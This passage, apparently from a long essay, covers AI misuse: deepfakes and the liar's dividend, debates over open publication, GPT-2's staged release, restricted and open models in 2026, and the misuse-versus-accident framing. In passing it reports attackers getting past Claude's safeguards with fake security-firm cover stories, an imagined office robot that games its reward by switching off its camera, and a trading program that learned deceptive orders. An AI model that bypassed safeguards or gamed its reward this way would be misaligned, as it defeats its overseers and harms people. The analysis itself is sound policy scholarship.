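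Political scientists have more general reasons to expect small effects. Most campaign advertising changes few votes. Schiff and colleagues summarise a similar argument, that false news makes up only a small part of what most people read and may mainly reach those who already have strong loyalties. A forged video is only one among the many things a voter has seen or heard about a candidate. On present evidence, the sceptics are probably right about votes, at least for advertisements. The chatbot experiments make this less certain for conversations, which campaigns have barely tried. Campaigns may also improve. Javaid (2026), in *Postmortem of AI ads*, expects the data from this election to help them aim future ads at very specific audiences.

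### When real recordings look fake

Those who disagree with the sceptics usually argue that forgeries can do harm without changing any votes. Travis Ridout, a co-director of the Wesleyan project, told Rogelberg that voters may decide they are "not going to believe anything". Brundage and colleagues thought that bots would help authoritarian governments even if they only reduced trust, because people who have given up finding the truth may accept whatever the authorities say.

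They also expected forgery to help guilty people, who could dismiss a real recording as fake. The legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron later called this the "liar's dividend", according to Brookings' *Watch out for false claims of deepfakes*.

A viewer doesn't have to be gullible or cynical for this to work. Let $g$ be the chance that an incriminating video appears if a politician is guilty, and $f$ the chance that one appears if the politician is innocent. After seeing a video, a sensible viewer should update as follows:

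$$\text{new odds of guilt} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{g}{f}.$$

Suppose the viewer initially thinks guilt is 10% likely (odds of 1 to 9) and $g$ is 50%. All the numbers here are invented. When forgery is difficult, $f$ might be 0.5%, so the video multiplies the odds by 100 and raises the probability of guilt to about 92%. If forgery becomes easy and $f$ rises to 10%, the same video multiplies the odds by only 5 and raises the probability to about 36%. The politician gains from this even if the video is real and nobody has ever believed a forgery.

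Schiff and colleagues tested whether politicians can gain support by falsely calling scandals fake, in five experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. Participants learned about real scandals, and some then saw a statement from the politician calling the story fake. When participants read about the scandal, the claim increased support for the politician more than an apology or silence did, and at least as much as a simple denial. When they watched video of the scandal, the claim mostly failed, although it worked in one study when the politician also attacked the other side.

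So lying helped, but mainly when there was no recording. That counts against the 2018 forecast that recordings would become less persuasive. However, the researchers first submitted their article in April 2022, when few people had seen a convincing AI-made video. Viewers who have since watched a fake video of Talarico might react differently.

The false claims also had no general effect on trust in the media, which weakens the reply to the sceptics. But a survey that shows people a few statements can't measure what years of forgeries might do. FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* cites a March 2026 poll in which 85% of Americans already thought AI-generated political content would spread misinformation about the midterms.

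Suspicion of fabricated media can also hurt people who are telling the truth. Around New Year 2019 the government of Gabon released a video of President Ali Bongo, who had been ill and out of sight for months. Opponents called it a deepfake, though nobody has shown that it was forged, and the suspicion helped provoke a failed military coup.

### Are people harder to protect than computers?

Brundage and colleagues thought people would probably be much harder to protect from manipulation than computers from hacking. As with drones, no single update can protect everyone. Filters are also harder to design, because manipulation often looks like ordinary argument. The chatbots in the British experiment persuaded people largely by giving them information, some of it false. A rule strict enough to stop that might also stop a lot of honest campaigning.

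But protection can also work on many people at once. In 2016 hackers stole emails from Hillary Clinton's campaign, and the leaks dominated the news for weeks. The following year, emails from Emmanuel Macron's campaign appeared just before the final vote in France, where the law forbids campaigning in the last hours before an election. Macron's opponent couldn't exploit them, and Macron won easily. Brundage and colleagues noted this contrast. The rule may deserve only part of the credit, because the French leak came so late.

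Party loyalty and stubbornness, which make honest persuasion difficult, also give people some natural protection against propaganda. Computers have no equivalent, and by late 2026 it was much easier to find documented damage from AI-assisted hacking than an election that AI had demonstrably changed. That comparison supports the sceptics less than it seems to, because persuasion, unlike data theft, usually leaves no traces. Some of the hacking also began with phishing, which relies on deceiving a person.

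## Proposals for keeping AI capabilities from attackers

Spam filters, anti-drone nets and election rules all deal with attackers who already have the means to attack. Brundage and colleagues also asked whether some of those means could be kept from attackers. They wanted to start a discussion, so they made four general recommendations and listed research topics instead of drafting laws.

"The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence: Forecasting, Prevention, and Mitigation" (2018) recommends that policymakers work closely with technical researchers and avoid hindering research unless the benefits justify it. It also recommends that researchers consider possible misuse when they choose projects, and warn the right people when they foresee harm. Under its third proposal, the AI field would borrow practices from areas with more experience of dual-use problems, such as computer security, where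 "red teams" attack their own organisation's systems to find weak points. The fourth is to bring more kinds of people into the discussion, including businesses, ethicists and the general public.

Part of this advice responds to a vicious circle that worried people at the Oxford workshop. Policymakers who don't understand the technology may write bad rules. Researchers who fear such rules and damage to their field's reputation then avoid the subject, so policymakers learn even less.

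The four research areas were lessons from computer security, new approaches to openness, a culture of responsibility among researchers, and technical and legal defences. Many of the ideas were fairly uncontroversial, such as ethics teaching and better privacy tools. A more ambitious idea was a chip that would prevent anyone from copying a trained model off it without deleting the original. The proposal that AI researchers should sometimes share less was the most contentious, because they were used to publishing nearly everything.

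### Three ways to share less

Researchers can publish a vague description of a result, an outline of the algorithm, working code, or a finished model with a tutorial. The more they publish, the less skill and computing power both students and fraudsters need to reproduce the result. Brundage and colleagues suggested three ways to limit this while keeping some openness.

One proposal is to assess the risks of research before publishing it. Researchers would consider what people could do with a capability if everyone had it, then decide how much to reveal. Computer security specialists often publish proof that an attack works but not a finished tool. One AI capability given as an example was software that imitates a particular person's voice, which the company Lyrebird was reportedly about to offer. An institution could hold back such a result until safeguards existed, and record who found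 it so that the researchers still got credit. The proposal only works if someone can recognise a dangerous capability in advance, and Brundage and colleagues left open whether this is possible.

Another proposal is to let people use a system through a central provider without giving them a copy. The provider can forbid harmful uses, limit how fast anyone uses the system, and charge for it. The fraudster in the earlier example who writes to everybody makes an average of one cent per letter, so an extra charge of two cents per letter would make the fraud unprofitable, but it would hardly affect a fraudster who picks rich victims. Attackers might also reconstruct the model from its answers.

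Central access also gives the provider a lot of power. Some workshop participants thought such concentration of power was the biggest threat from AI.

The remaining option is to share sensitive results only within a trusted group. Members might have to agree to random inspections and show that their security is good. An AI system that finds software flaws would suit this arrangement, because the members could repair the flaws before criminals had the same system. If the group found no danger, it would publish the results. Somebody has to decide who is trustworthy, and those left out may include honest researchers who would have found a problem that the members missed.

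Brundage and colleagues warned that concerns about misuse "should not be used as an excuse" for more secrecy than safety requires, for instance when a company really wants to protect its business. They asked anyone who withholds research to give their reasons publicly. This request is sensible but hard to enforce, because outsiders can't easily judge the danger of something they haven't seen. Developers can also have mixed motives. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it cited both competition and safety as reasons for not revealing the model's size or training method.

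### OpenAI and "Dr. Evil"

The argument over openness had begun two years before the 2018 report. In December 2015 Elon Musk, Sam Altman and others announced OpenAI, a non-profit whose backers had pledged more than $1 billion. The founders feared that a single company might control an extremely powerful AI, and planned to make their work available to everyone. The journalist Steven Levy asked whether this would also empower "Dr. Evil". Altman answered that most people are good, and that many AIs, held by many people, would stop the occasional bad actor.

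Scott Alexander replied within days in *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), on his blog Slate Star Codex. He was less worried about Dr. Evil than about "Dr. Amoral", a developer who wants to finish first and doesn't bother with safety. If careful researchers publish everything they know, Dr. Amoral can use their work and skip the years of testing, so openness lets the most careless developer set the pace. Alexander thought that anyone who could control the first superintelligence at all, even Dr. Evil, would be doing better than he expected. But he added that if AI could become overwhelmingly powerful very quickly and still obey its owner, Dr. Evil would be a real danger, and nobody should give him the research.

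Altman's answer depends on how much damage one bad actor can do before the others react. Suppose that $N$ people have a dangerous capability, and that each has a probability $m$ of trying to use it catastrophically in a given year. The chance that nobody tries is

$$(1-m)^N.$$

Suppose each person with access to a capability has a 0.1% chance of trying to misuse it, a figure invented for illustration. The chance that nobody tries is then 99.5% for five people and practically zero for 10,000, of whom about ten would try. Altman is right to favor spreading the capability if the other 9,990 can reliably stop those ten, but spreading it is a terrible idea if a single successful attack does irreversible harm.

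*Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (Bostrom, 2016) uses a microorganism that is cheap to make and extremely expensive to defend against as its example of irreversible harm. Nobody knew whether advanced AI would lead to weapons like that, but Bostrom argued that if it did, a world with many independent actors would be more likely to suffer from them. He also discussed careless developers. If a safety mechanism takes six months to build and test after the rest of the AI is finished, a developer with a long lead can accept the delay, but one with rivals close behind may not be able to.

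Openness also affects who is in the race, as a simple model in a footnote to Bostrom's paper illustrates. Building an AI takes $k$ key ideas, and each researcher comes up with any given idea at a rate $r$ per year. Over $y$ years, a lone researcher finds it with probability $p = 1-e^{-ry}$ and a group of $n$ finds it with probability $q = 1-e^{-rny}$. If everyone works in secret, the group is

$$\left(\frac{q}{p}\right)^k$$

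times as likely as the loner to find all the ideas. For $ry = 0.01$ and a group of 100, $q/p$ is about 64. If three ideas are missing, the group's advantage is about 256,000 to 1. If other people have already published two of the three, it falls to 64 to 1. Publication therefore helps lone researchers most, including malicious ones. The model leaves out computing power, however, and Bostrom noted that if this turned out to be the scarce resource, openness would favour those who were already rich and powerful.

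He expected openness to do more good than harm in the near term, and he favoured sharing safety methods and goals even in the long term. Outsiders who can examine a system may also notice dangers that its developers would prefer not to see. He objected mainly to open code and science close to the arrival of superintelligence, but most of the attacks in the 2018 report do not require superintelligence.

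Others thought secrecy was the greater danger. Hibbard (2016), in *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, answered Alexander by calling for public opposition to secret, large-scale AI projects. Pistono and Yampolskiy argued that closed code is ideal for hiding a malevolent AI, because its makers can cite trade secrecy or "national security" to keep inspectors away. They called the existence of proprietary software unethical and described OpenAI as a promising step. But they also worried that open code would help less skilled people do harm, and said it was unclear how to prevent this.

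OpenAI's founders were less committed to openness than they seemed. In an early email quoted in Willison (2024), Ilya Sutskever, one of the founders, accepted the argument about unscrupulous developers and wrote that as AI gets closer, "it's totally OK to not share the science". He added that until then sharing would help with recruitment, so openness can also have a commercial motive.

### The staged release of GPT-2

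In February 2019 OpenAI put the idea of withholding a model into practice with GPT-2, a language model that could continue a piece of writing for several coherent paragraphs. OpenAI feared that people would use it for fake news, impersonation, abusive posts, spam and phishing, so it published a paper and a small version of the model but withheld the training data, the training code and the full model. Brundage, Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, who had co-written the 2018 report, were among the seven people who wrote the announcement, *Better language models and their implications* (2019).

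At first it gave no date for releasing the rest. In May it adopted what it called a staged release, with a larger version every few months. A version's size is its number of parameters, the numerical settings that training adjusts.

| 2019 | Largest version available to the public |
|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters |
| May | 355 million |
| August | 774 million |
| November | 1.5 billion (the full model) |

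The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, criticised how OpenAI had withheld the full model. OpenAI had published only a list of general risks, and had let some journalists try the model before independent researchers could. It had also called the decision an experiment in "responsible disclosure", although no company could patch people's willingness to believe fake news. EFF feared that large companies would follow OpenAI's example and publish less, and it wanted academics to have the full model.

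Other critics doubted that withholding the model achieved much. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019) argued that the hard part of developing a technology is usually showing that it is possible, which OpenAI had already done. By August, OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated the model. One student in Munich decided against publishing a copy after talking to other researchers, but a group at Brown University published one. Vanya Cohen, who worked on the Brown copy, said in MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) that secrecy slowed work on countermeasures more than it slowed replication, because models like GPT-2 were the best tools for detecting their own output.

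OpenAI looked for misuse of GPT-2 on websites and forums with a history of disinformation and hate campaigns. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) reported in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* that some people had discussed misusing the model but had little technical understanding. Much of the interest probably came from press coverage, and it had declined by mid-May. When OpenAI released the full model in November, it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

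As Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged, this is weak evidence about criminals and governments that don't discuss their plans on public forums. They knew that several governments had experimented with language models. Partners at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies had also shown that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies. OpenAI's detector recognised about 95% of the full model's text, but OpenAI considered it too unreliable to use alone. If such a detector also flagged 5% of genuine writing, it would wrongly flag 50,000 of every million genuine posts.

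The lack of visible misuse doesn't show that delaying GPT-2's release prevented any. The model was still hard to use for fraud, because someone had to check and correct what it wrote. Solaiman and colleagues expected the danger to grow once unskilled people had an easy public interface to a text generator, and they correctly identified that interface as what was missing. This complicates the case for giving access only through a central provider. The provider can monitor its users and cut them off, but a convenient service also gives the technology to people who could not have run the model themselves.

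The experiment had more effect as a precedent. Peter Eckersley, who also co-wrote the 2018 report, called it useful because it made researchers discuss when and how to publish. Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, thought the staged release hadn't helped much in this case but might help in later ones. Later developers couldn't always control the timing. In 2022 Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service before releasing the model itself, and according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), someone leaked the model 12 days later.

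### Restricted and open models in 2026

Anthropic now combines central access with a trusted group by offering one model in two forms. Claude Fable is available to everyone and has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Claude Mythos has some of these safeguards removed. TechSpot's *Anthropic launches powerful Fable 5 model publicly* (2026) reported that about 150 organisations received an early version of Mythos from April 2026. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), organisations doing beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can now apply for access.

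When Fable first came out in June, a weaker model answered requests on some risky topics instead of Fable. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions and sometimes affected harmless requests. Most of the affected users were probably harmless. If 4% of sessions were affected and one session in 1,000 was malicious (both invented figures), at least 39 of every 40 affected sessions would be innocent. Honest security researchers would be affected most often, because their requests look like an attacker's.

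Vetting reduces this problem because access depends on who is asking as well as on the request. The hackers who got past Claude's training by claiming to work for security firms would have had to prove it. But vetting doesn't help if someone steals an approved organisation's access, and it leaves a private company to decide who counts as a legitimate defender.

None of these controls work on an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download. Its developer can't watch the users or withdraw access, so any precautions have to come before release. The Chinese company Moonshot tried this with Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, when, as AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) noted, fears of AI-powered hacking were growing. It removed material about cyberattacks from the training data. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its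 hacking skills*, gives the results on a hacking test:

| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Previous Kimi model | 33% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the removal | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81% |

Removing the material eliminated 9.5 points of the 57.5-point gain, or about a sixth. The released model is still far better at hacking than its predecessor, probably because hacking relies on general programming skill, which Moonshot had good reason to keep improving. People who download the model can also train it on the missing material.

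Alexander returned to the subject in 2026, in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*. He estimated that the best closed models were about six months ahead of the best open ones, and had been for several years. Restricting a closed model may therefore give defenders only about six months before a comparable open model appears. That may be enough time to fix a web browser, but not to change how millions of people recognise a voice on the phone.

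He no longer opposed openness as he had in 2015, when he assumed that AI would consist of clever algorithms and that anyone with a leaked copy could therefore compete with the leading laboratories. Improving a model takes enormous computing power, and most people who download one can use it but can't take it much further. He still expected criminals to use open models, but thought governments would ban them after they first caused serious damage, so campaigning for an earlier ban wasn't worth the political downsides. This reasoning is plausible for hacking, where small disasters are likely to come before large ones. He admitted that it is less certain for biological attacks, which are so rare that the first one using AI might be very deadly.

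The earlier warning about commercial motives applies to both sides of the debate over open-weight AI. In 2026, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Meta and more than a hundred others signed a letter supporting it. Anthropic did not sign, and said it supported open models without dangerous capabilities. Nvidia sells chips to people who run any kind of model, while Anthropic sells access to closed ones. These interests don't make either company's argument wrong, but they are reasons to ask both for evidence.

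### Who gets defended?

Brundage and colleagues did not expect secrecy to be enough, because some developers would not comply and well-funded attackers could steal the code. They thought restrictions would work better against less capable attackers, particularly alongside more secure systems. So they also considered what the balance between attack and defence might be after 2023, once both sides were using AI widely but still needed people.

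Brundage and colleagues expected defences to succeed where the solution is apparent, requires little new coordination, and suits the people who have to pay for it. A large email provider, for example, knows how to build a spam filter, can install it without anyone's permission, and loses customers if it doesn't. Governments and big companies have the most to lose, so they are likely to buy protection early. The paper concluded that the largest harms, such as an attack on a facility that holds weapons of mass destruction, were the least likely.

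Most potential victims are individuals, smaller businesses, poor states and companies that are slow to adopt new technology. They can't develop their own defences, so they need protection built into the products they use, and the makers of those products may not have enough reason to provide it. For example, criminals can take over thousands of badly protected cameras and use them to attack a website, but the website's owner has no say in how manufacturers build the cameras.

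Brundage and colleagues thought some defences would need regulation because a manufacturer can have too little reason to pay for security that mostly protects other people. As an invented example, suppose better security would add \$2 to the cost of a camera, and each camera without it causes an average of \$10 of damage to other people and \$0.50 in lost sales for its maker. The maker won't spend \$2 to save \$0.50, even though the spending would prevent \$10.50 of losses in total. If the law made the maker pay a fifth of the damage to others, the maker's own loss would rise to \$2.50 and the better security would be worth buying.

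They thought cheap protection was most likely to come from technology giants or from non-profits, such as the makers of Firefox. The giants see attacks on an enormous scale and can protect all their customers at once. But relying on them gives them even more data and power, which OpenAI's founders had wanted to avoid.

General defences spread more easily than specific ones. A single method of authenticating photographs, video and sound would help more people than a separate tool for each. If every new attack needs its own remedy, somebody has to keep paying for new ones, and victims with little money are likely to get them last. Brundage and colleagues also expected governments to weaponise the attacks that proved hardest to stop, and thought any balance between attackers and defenders would probably be short-lived.

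The access programmes of 2026 favour organisations that were already likely to defend themselves. A software company with early access to Mythos can find and fix flaws in its own products before criminals have a comparable model. A small hospital that runs those products benefits only if the company makes the fixes and the hospital's staff install them.

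## How deliberate misuse joined the lists of AI dangers

Anthropic now restricts one version of its best model to vetted organisations because it expects some customers to use it to attack people. Few AI safety researchers planned for such customers in 2015. By February 2019, Zwetsloot and Dafoe described dividing AI risks into misuse and accidents as "a prevailing approach in the field". Better technology, the arrival of security experts, the events of 2016, or a wish to answer sceptics might explain the change. Dates can help test these explanations, since a cause has to come before its effect.

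### Four explanations and their dates

The funder Open Philanthropy, which then belonged partly to the charity evaluator GiveWell, had already listed misuse alongside accidents in August 2015. GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015) refers to "intentional misuse or catastrophic accidents" and gives weapons and social control as examples of misuse. The same text is also published under the funder's present name, as Coefficient Giving's *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

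| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| August 2015 | Open Philanthropy names misuse and accidents together |
| November 2015 | Yampolskiy publishes his classification |
| March 2016 | Twitter users get Microsoft's chatbot Tay to post racist abuse |
| May 2016 | Pistono and Yampolskiy publish their paper on malevolent AI |
| June 2016 | Amodei and colleagues publish their paper on accidents |
| August 2016 | Machines hack one another in DARPA's contest |
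| November 2016 | The US presidential election |
| February 2017 | The Oxford workshop on "bad actor risks" |
| February 2018 | The report on malicious use |

The technology available to attackers can't explain why deliberate misuse appeared in the texts of 2015. The DARPA contest and the program that wrote phishing messages on Twitter both came later, and Yampolskiy wrote mostly about machines that nobody had. Some attacks on learning systems were older, and Brundage and colleagues cite papers from 2012 and 2013 for data poisoning and adversarial examples. Progress in machine learning better explains why Brundage and 25 colleagues could later fill a report with dangers from the next five years and leave superintelligence for the conclusion.

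The security and arms-control experts also arrived late. The Oxford workshop included the security researchers Ross Anderson and Ben Laurie and specialists in autonomous weapons such as Rebecca Crootof. Two authors from the security company Endgame joined afterwards. These experts made the report far more concrete than Yampolskiy's list, but the organisers had chosen the subject before inviting anyone, so the experts came partly because of the new interest.

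The election, three months before the workshop, probably helps explain why propaganda got the same rank as hacking. Several of the report's sources on propaganda are from 2017, including Senate testimony about Russian influence campaigns. Yet in November 2017 Charisi and colleagues still called intentional misuse "often overlooked", and used Tay to show that people can corrupt a system without technical knowledge.

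Of these explanations, only the wish to answer sceptics comes from an author writing in 2015. Yampolskiy argued that critics who dismissed the dangers as side effects had no answer to AI that is "dangerous by design", and so couldn't undermine the importance of AI safety research. He was defending his field as well as describing a danger. Brundage and colleagues didn't argue with the sceptics, but their five-year limit had a similar advantage, because people who consider superintelligence a fantasy can still worry about fraud.

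The sceptics help to explain why work on the subject began, and technology and the events of 2016 explain much of what the 2018 report contains. This combination fits the dates better than any single cause, though it doesn't establish the authors' private motives.

### The same people and the same money

In the summer of 2015, the Future of Life Institute chose 37 research teams from nearly 300 applicants and planned to give them about \$7 million. Most of the money came from Elon Musk. Open Philanthropy added \$1,186,000 because the programme had more good proposals than it could afford.

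One of the grants, for \$100,000, went to Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI) for a study of how people might build superintelligence. According to GCRI's *FLI Artificial Superintelligence Project*, Yampolskiy was one of three people on the team. Kumar (2016), in *AI Researcher Seth Baum*, lists two publications from the project, Yampolskiy's classification and his paper with Pistono, which are two of the four main texts on deliberate harm.

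The emphasis on malice seems to have been Yampolskiy's own, not the funders'. The Future of Life Institute's *\$11M AI safety research program launched* refers to "unintended, or even potentially disastrous, consequences". Baum's model separated the possibility that people would design a harmful superintelligence from the possibility that one would become harmful by itself, but people could also design a harmful one by mistake.

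The same programme supported three other people who later co-wrote the 2018 report. Heather Roff studied human control of weapons, Owain Evans worked on inferring people's preferences from their often irrational choices, and Jacob Steinhardt ran a summer school. The Institute also recommended \$1.5 million for a research centre under Nick Bostrom, whose Oxford institute later co-organised the workshop. At least one grant dealt with attackers, funding Benjamin Rubinstein to build tools for testing how well learning systems withstand someone who manipulates their data.

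Several researchers who worked on accidents attended the workshop, including Jan Leike, Victoria Krakovna, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Dario Amodei. Eight months earlier, Amodei and his co-authors had published "Concrete Problems in AI Safety". His attendance was consistent with that paper, which had set security aside only to concentrate on accidents. Helen Toner, who worked at Open Philanthropy when she co-wrote the 2018 report on misuse, later wrote about accidents. In *AI Accidents*, Arnold and Toner (2021) warned that accidents would do more damage as AI spread into cars, power plants and weapons.

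Misuse thus joined the list largely because a small, well-connected group widened its own subject. The group did not have to win over a hostile field, which may be why the change took only about three years. Support still had limits. Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, explains in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* that he made AI risk a major priority in 2016. But *Killer Robots and the Many Ways in Which AI Could Go Wrong* quotes him as not wanting to "let misuse scenarios dominate our thinking".

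### "Just add your own goals"

In 2015 Yampolskiy expected off-the-shelf software with a "just add goals" architecture, which would make it easier to order an AI to do something illegal. Six months later Pistono and Yampolskiy changed the phrase to "just add your own goals" and applied it to an off-the-shelf superintelligence. They connected the idea to Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. If so, the damage depends on "whose bidding the system is doing".

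The conclusion of the 2018 report contains the same five words, followed by nearly the same remark about whose orders the systems follow. Yampolskiy co-wrote the report and probably supplied the passage. Its warning is milder than the 2016 version, in which the damage might be "unprecedented in the history of humankind", and says only that it might be unprecedented "in certain domains". The passage is explicitly about the longer term, beyond the report's five-year limit, and it introduces Yampolskiy's older worry about very powerful machines, which the rest of the report leaves out.

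The phrase turned out to describe language models well, since anyone can give them a goal by typing it in ordinary words. However, Brundage and colleagues expected attackers to add the goals by hacking a system or building a new one. The spies who used Claude in 2025 mostly typed requests, but they also needed a cover story to get past its training, which "just add" doesn't account for.

### Were they the first?

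Each group of authors claimed to have done something new, and the narrower claims hold up better than the broad ones. Yampolskiy wrote that his paper was, to the best of his knowledge, the first attempt to systematically classify the pathways to malevolent AI. He may well be right, though he drew on a map of AI failures that Alexey Turchin had published in July 2015.

Pistono and Yampolskiy went further in their conclusion, writing that "intentional malice in design" had not been addressed in the scientific literature, though Yampolskiy had discussed it in a paper the year before. Both papers quote at length from an article he published in 2012, which warned that viruses and spyware would become far more dangerous if they were truly intelligent. The computer scientist Bill Joy had warned in *Wired* in 2000 that genetics, nanotechnology and robotics would let individuals or small groups cause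 mass destruction. In 2014 the philosopher John Searle wrote that it was easy to imagine someone programming robots to kill every person they recognised.

Brundage and colleagues claimed only that nobody had analysed AI and malicious intent "comprehensively". On the same page they acknowledged that a recent report covered similar ground.

Malware, military robots and ill-intentioned users were therefore familiar subjects. Yampolskiy's contribution was to put them in the same table as bugs and badly chosen goals, so that readers could compare them. Brundage and colleagues added an argument about why AI would change many kinds of attack at once, and gave AI researchers some of the responsibility for preventing them. Earlier writers on malware had mostly addressed computer security specialists, who can't decide what an AI laboratory publishes.

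### Parallel catalogues

*Artificial Intelligence and National Security* (2017), by Greg Allen and Taniel Chan, compares AI with earlier military technologies such as nuclear weapons and aircraft. It concentrates on how AI would affect American power and gives less space to crime. Allen later co-wrote *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) with 25 others.

In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute held a conference at Asilomar in California, where participants agreed on 23 principles for AI. They opposed an arms race in lethal autonomous weapons and said that designers share responsibility for the "misuse" of their systems. The principles attracted thousands of signatures, but they did not list any kinds of misuse, so they gave designers little idea of what to prevent.

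Turchin and Denkenberger (2018), in *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence*, covered only disasters that would end civilisation or kill everyone. They complained that public debate focused on unemployment and the paperclip machine, and found the actual risks much more diverse. Neither danger involves malice, which supports Yampolskiy's complaint that malice was neglected. But Turchin had commented on a draft of Yampolskiy's classification, so the two catalogues came from the same circle.

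Thomas King and colleagues at Oxford started from criminal law and searched the academic literature for crimes that AI might help people commit, including fraud, drug trafficking and harassment. In one of their examples, a trading program in a simulated market learned by trial and error to place fake orders that mislead other traders. People go to prison for doing this on purpose, but nobody had told the program to do it. It is hard to say whether this is a crime or a malfunction, and the usual division of AI dangers into misuse and accidents does not settle the question.

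### What Zwetsloot and Dafoe thought the division hides

Zwetsloot and Dafoe objected more generally to dividing AI risks into misuse and accidents. They argued that people who think in these terms look mainly at the last step before the harm, where a person abuses a system or a system fails, and so propose remedies for that step, such as punishing the person or training better engineers. In their view, the causes often go back much further, to a situation that pushes many people towards the same dangerous choice.

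Their historical example is the outbreak of the First World War. According to one interpretation, Europe's railway timetables were so tightly coordinated that a government had to mobilise its whole army quickly or not at all, which made it harder to wait during a crisis. Historians still dispute how much the railways mattered, but if the interpretation is right, the railways helped to start the war even though they worked as planned.

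AI might weaken nuclear deterrence without anyone misusing it or any AI system failing. A country deters attack partly by hiding missiles and submarines that would survive a first strike. If AI made them easier to find, a government might fear losing them and strike first in a crisis, even if it only wanted to defend itself.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe also examined a crash in early 2018 in which one of Uber's self-driving cars killed a pedestrian. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the pedestrian early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, but engineers had turned the brake off. They feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look worse than its competitors, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of closing the project. Better engineers might have helped, but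 they would have faced the same pressure.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe compared such situations to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope is so steep than who set it off. If $n$ hikers cross the slope and each has a chance $p$ of starting the avalanche, the chance that at least one of them does is

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

With 20 hikers and a 10% chance each (invented figures), the risk is about 88%. Keeping one hiker at home reduces it only to 86%, while changing the slope to halve everyone's chance reduces it to 64%. With two hikers, either change reduces the risk from 19% to about 10%. The structural argument is therefore strongest where many people have a dangerous capability, and weaker where only two or three companies do.

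*Clarifications about structural risk from AI* warns against treating structural risk as a third category alongside misuse and accidents. The Uber crash was an accident that also had structural causes, so it makes little sense to ask what share of all AI risk is structural. Some later catalogues still use a separate category. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) lists malicious use first, followed by races between developers, failures within organisations, and AI systems that escape control. These categories are close to Yampolskiy's four columns, except that the environmental danger is now competition instead of cosmic rays and alien signals.

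In *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, Krueger (2023) wanted people to stop using the division without qualification. Krueger argued that hardly anyone wants to destroy the world, but many people will accept some risk of it for a large personal benefit. In Krueger's view, "misuse" makes these people sound like villains, and "accident" makes the result sound unforeseeable. Several readers objected that people are often to blame for accidents. For example, the official commission on the accident at Three Mile Island assigned plenty of blame for the partial meltdown.

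A comment on *Clarifications* borrows five grades from the law that could resolve this dispute: intent, a known side effect, recklessness, negligence and pure accident. The engineers who switched off the brake did not intend to kill anyone, but they could have known that they were making a crash more likely. That suggests recklessness or negligence, which are more exact descriptions than "misuse" or "accident".

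### Two mixed cases

Suppose criminals steal a model from its developer and use it to lock companies' files for ransom. They tell it to avoid hospitals, because deaths would bring more police attention, but it mistakes a hospital's network for a company's and locks those files too. The extortion is malicious use, but the harm to patients is an accident, since neither the developer nor the thieves intended it. Something similar happened without AI in May 2017, when the WannaCry ransomware, which spread using a hacking tool stolen from the US National Security Agency, disrupted British hospitals that its makers had probably not singled out.

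In another case, the attacker exploits a fault in the system's design. Amodei and colleagues imagined an office robot that is rewarded when it sees no mess, and so learns to switch off its own camera. If the same camera guarded the building at night, a burglar who knew about the fault could drop litter by the door, wait for the robot to switch off the camera, and walk in. Brundage and colleagues had this kind of attack in mind when they listed badly designed goals among the weaknesses that attackers could exploit, citing Amodei and colleagues.

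| Remedy | Stolen model | Office robot |
|---|---|---|
| Correct the fault | Spares the hospital, but the extortion continues | Stops this burglary and others like it |
| Stop the attacker | Prevents all the harm | Stops one burglar, but the robot still blinds itself |

One of Krueger's readers, Rob Bensinger, suggested counting mixed cases as accidents, reasoning that if a would-be dictator builds an AI and can't control it, the dictator's intentions no longer matter. That works for a machine that ignores its owner completely, but less well for the stolen model, which mostly did what the thieves asked and whose developer could have prevented everything by guarding it better.

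The robot is also an exception to the rule that alignment research does nothing about misuse. A system that pursues its owner's goals is harder for outsiders to exploit, so the research protects the owner from burglars, but it doesn't stop the owner from using the system to harm others.

### Who has to act

The best defence of the division between misuse and accidents is that it helps people decide who should do what. Another of Krueger's readers compared AI with guns, arguing that an accidental shooting on a film set calls for better safety procedures, a school shooting for laws and security, and a war for diplomacy. Krueger answered that AI is very unlike a gun and that the division had nearly always done more harm than good in the writing he remembered. But Zwetsloot and Dafoe themselves described the two older perspectives much as the reader did, saying that the misuse perspective directs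 attention to an attacker's motives and access, and the accident perspective to an engineer's competence and caution.

This defence holds for the mixed cases if people ask about both misuse and accident in every case, rather than picking one label and looking for one culprit. For the stolen model, asking about misuse leads to the developer's security and the police, while asking about accident leads to the model's reliability.

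The division also prevents the misunderstanding that AI is dangerous only when bad people use it. In 2015 Yampolskiy complained that specialists thought only of mistakes. By 2023 two of Krueger's readers were complaining that newcomers kept assuming the danger must come from misuse, however often someone explained that a machine might do harm that nobody wanted.

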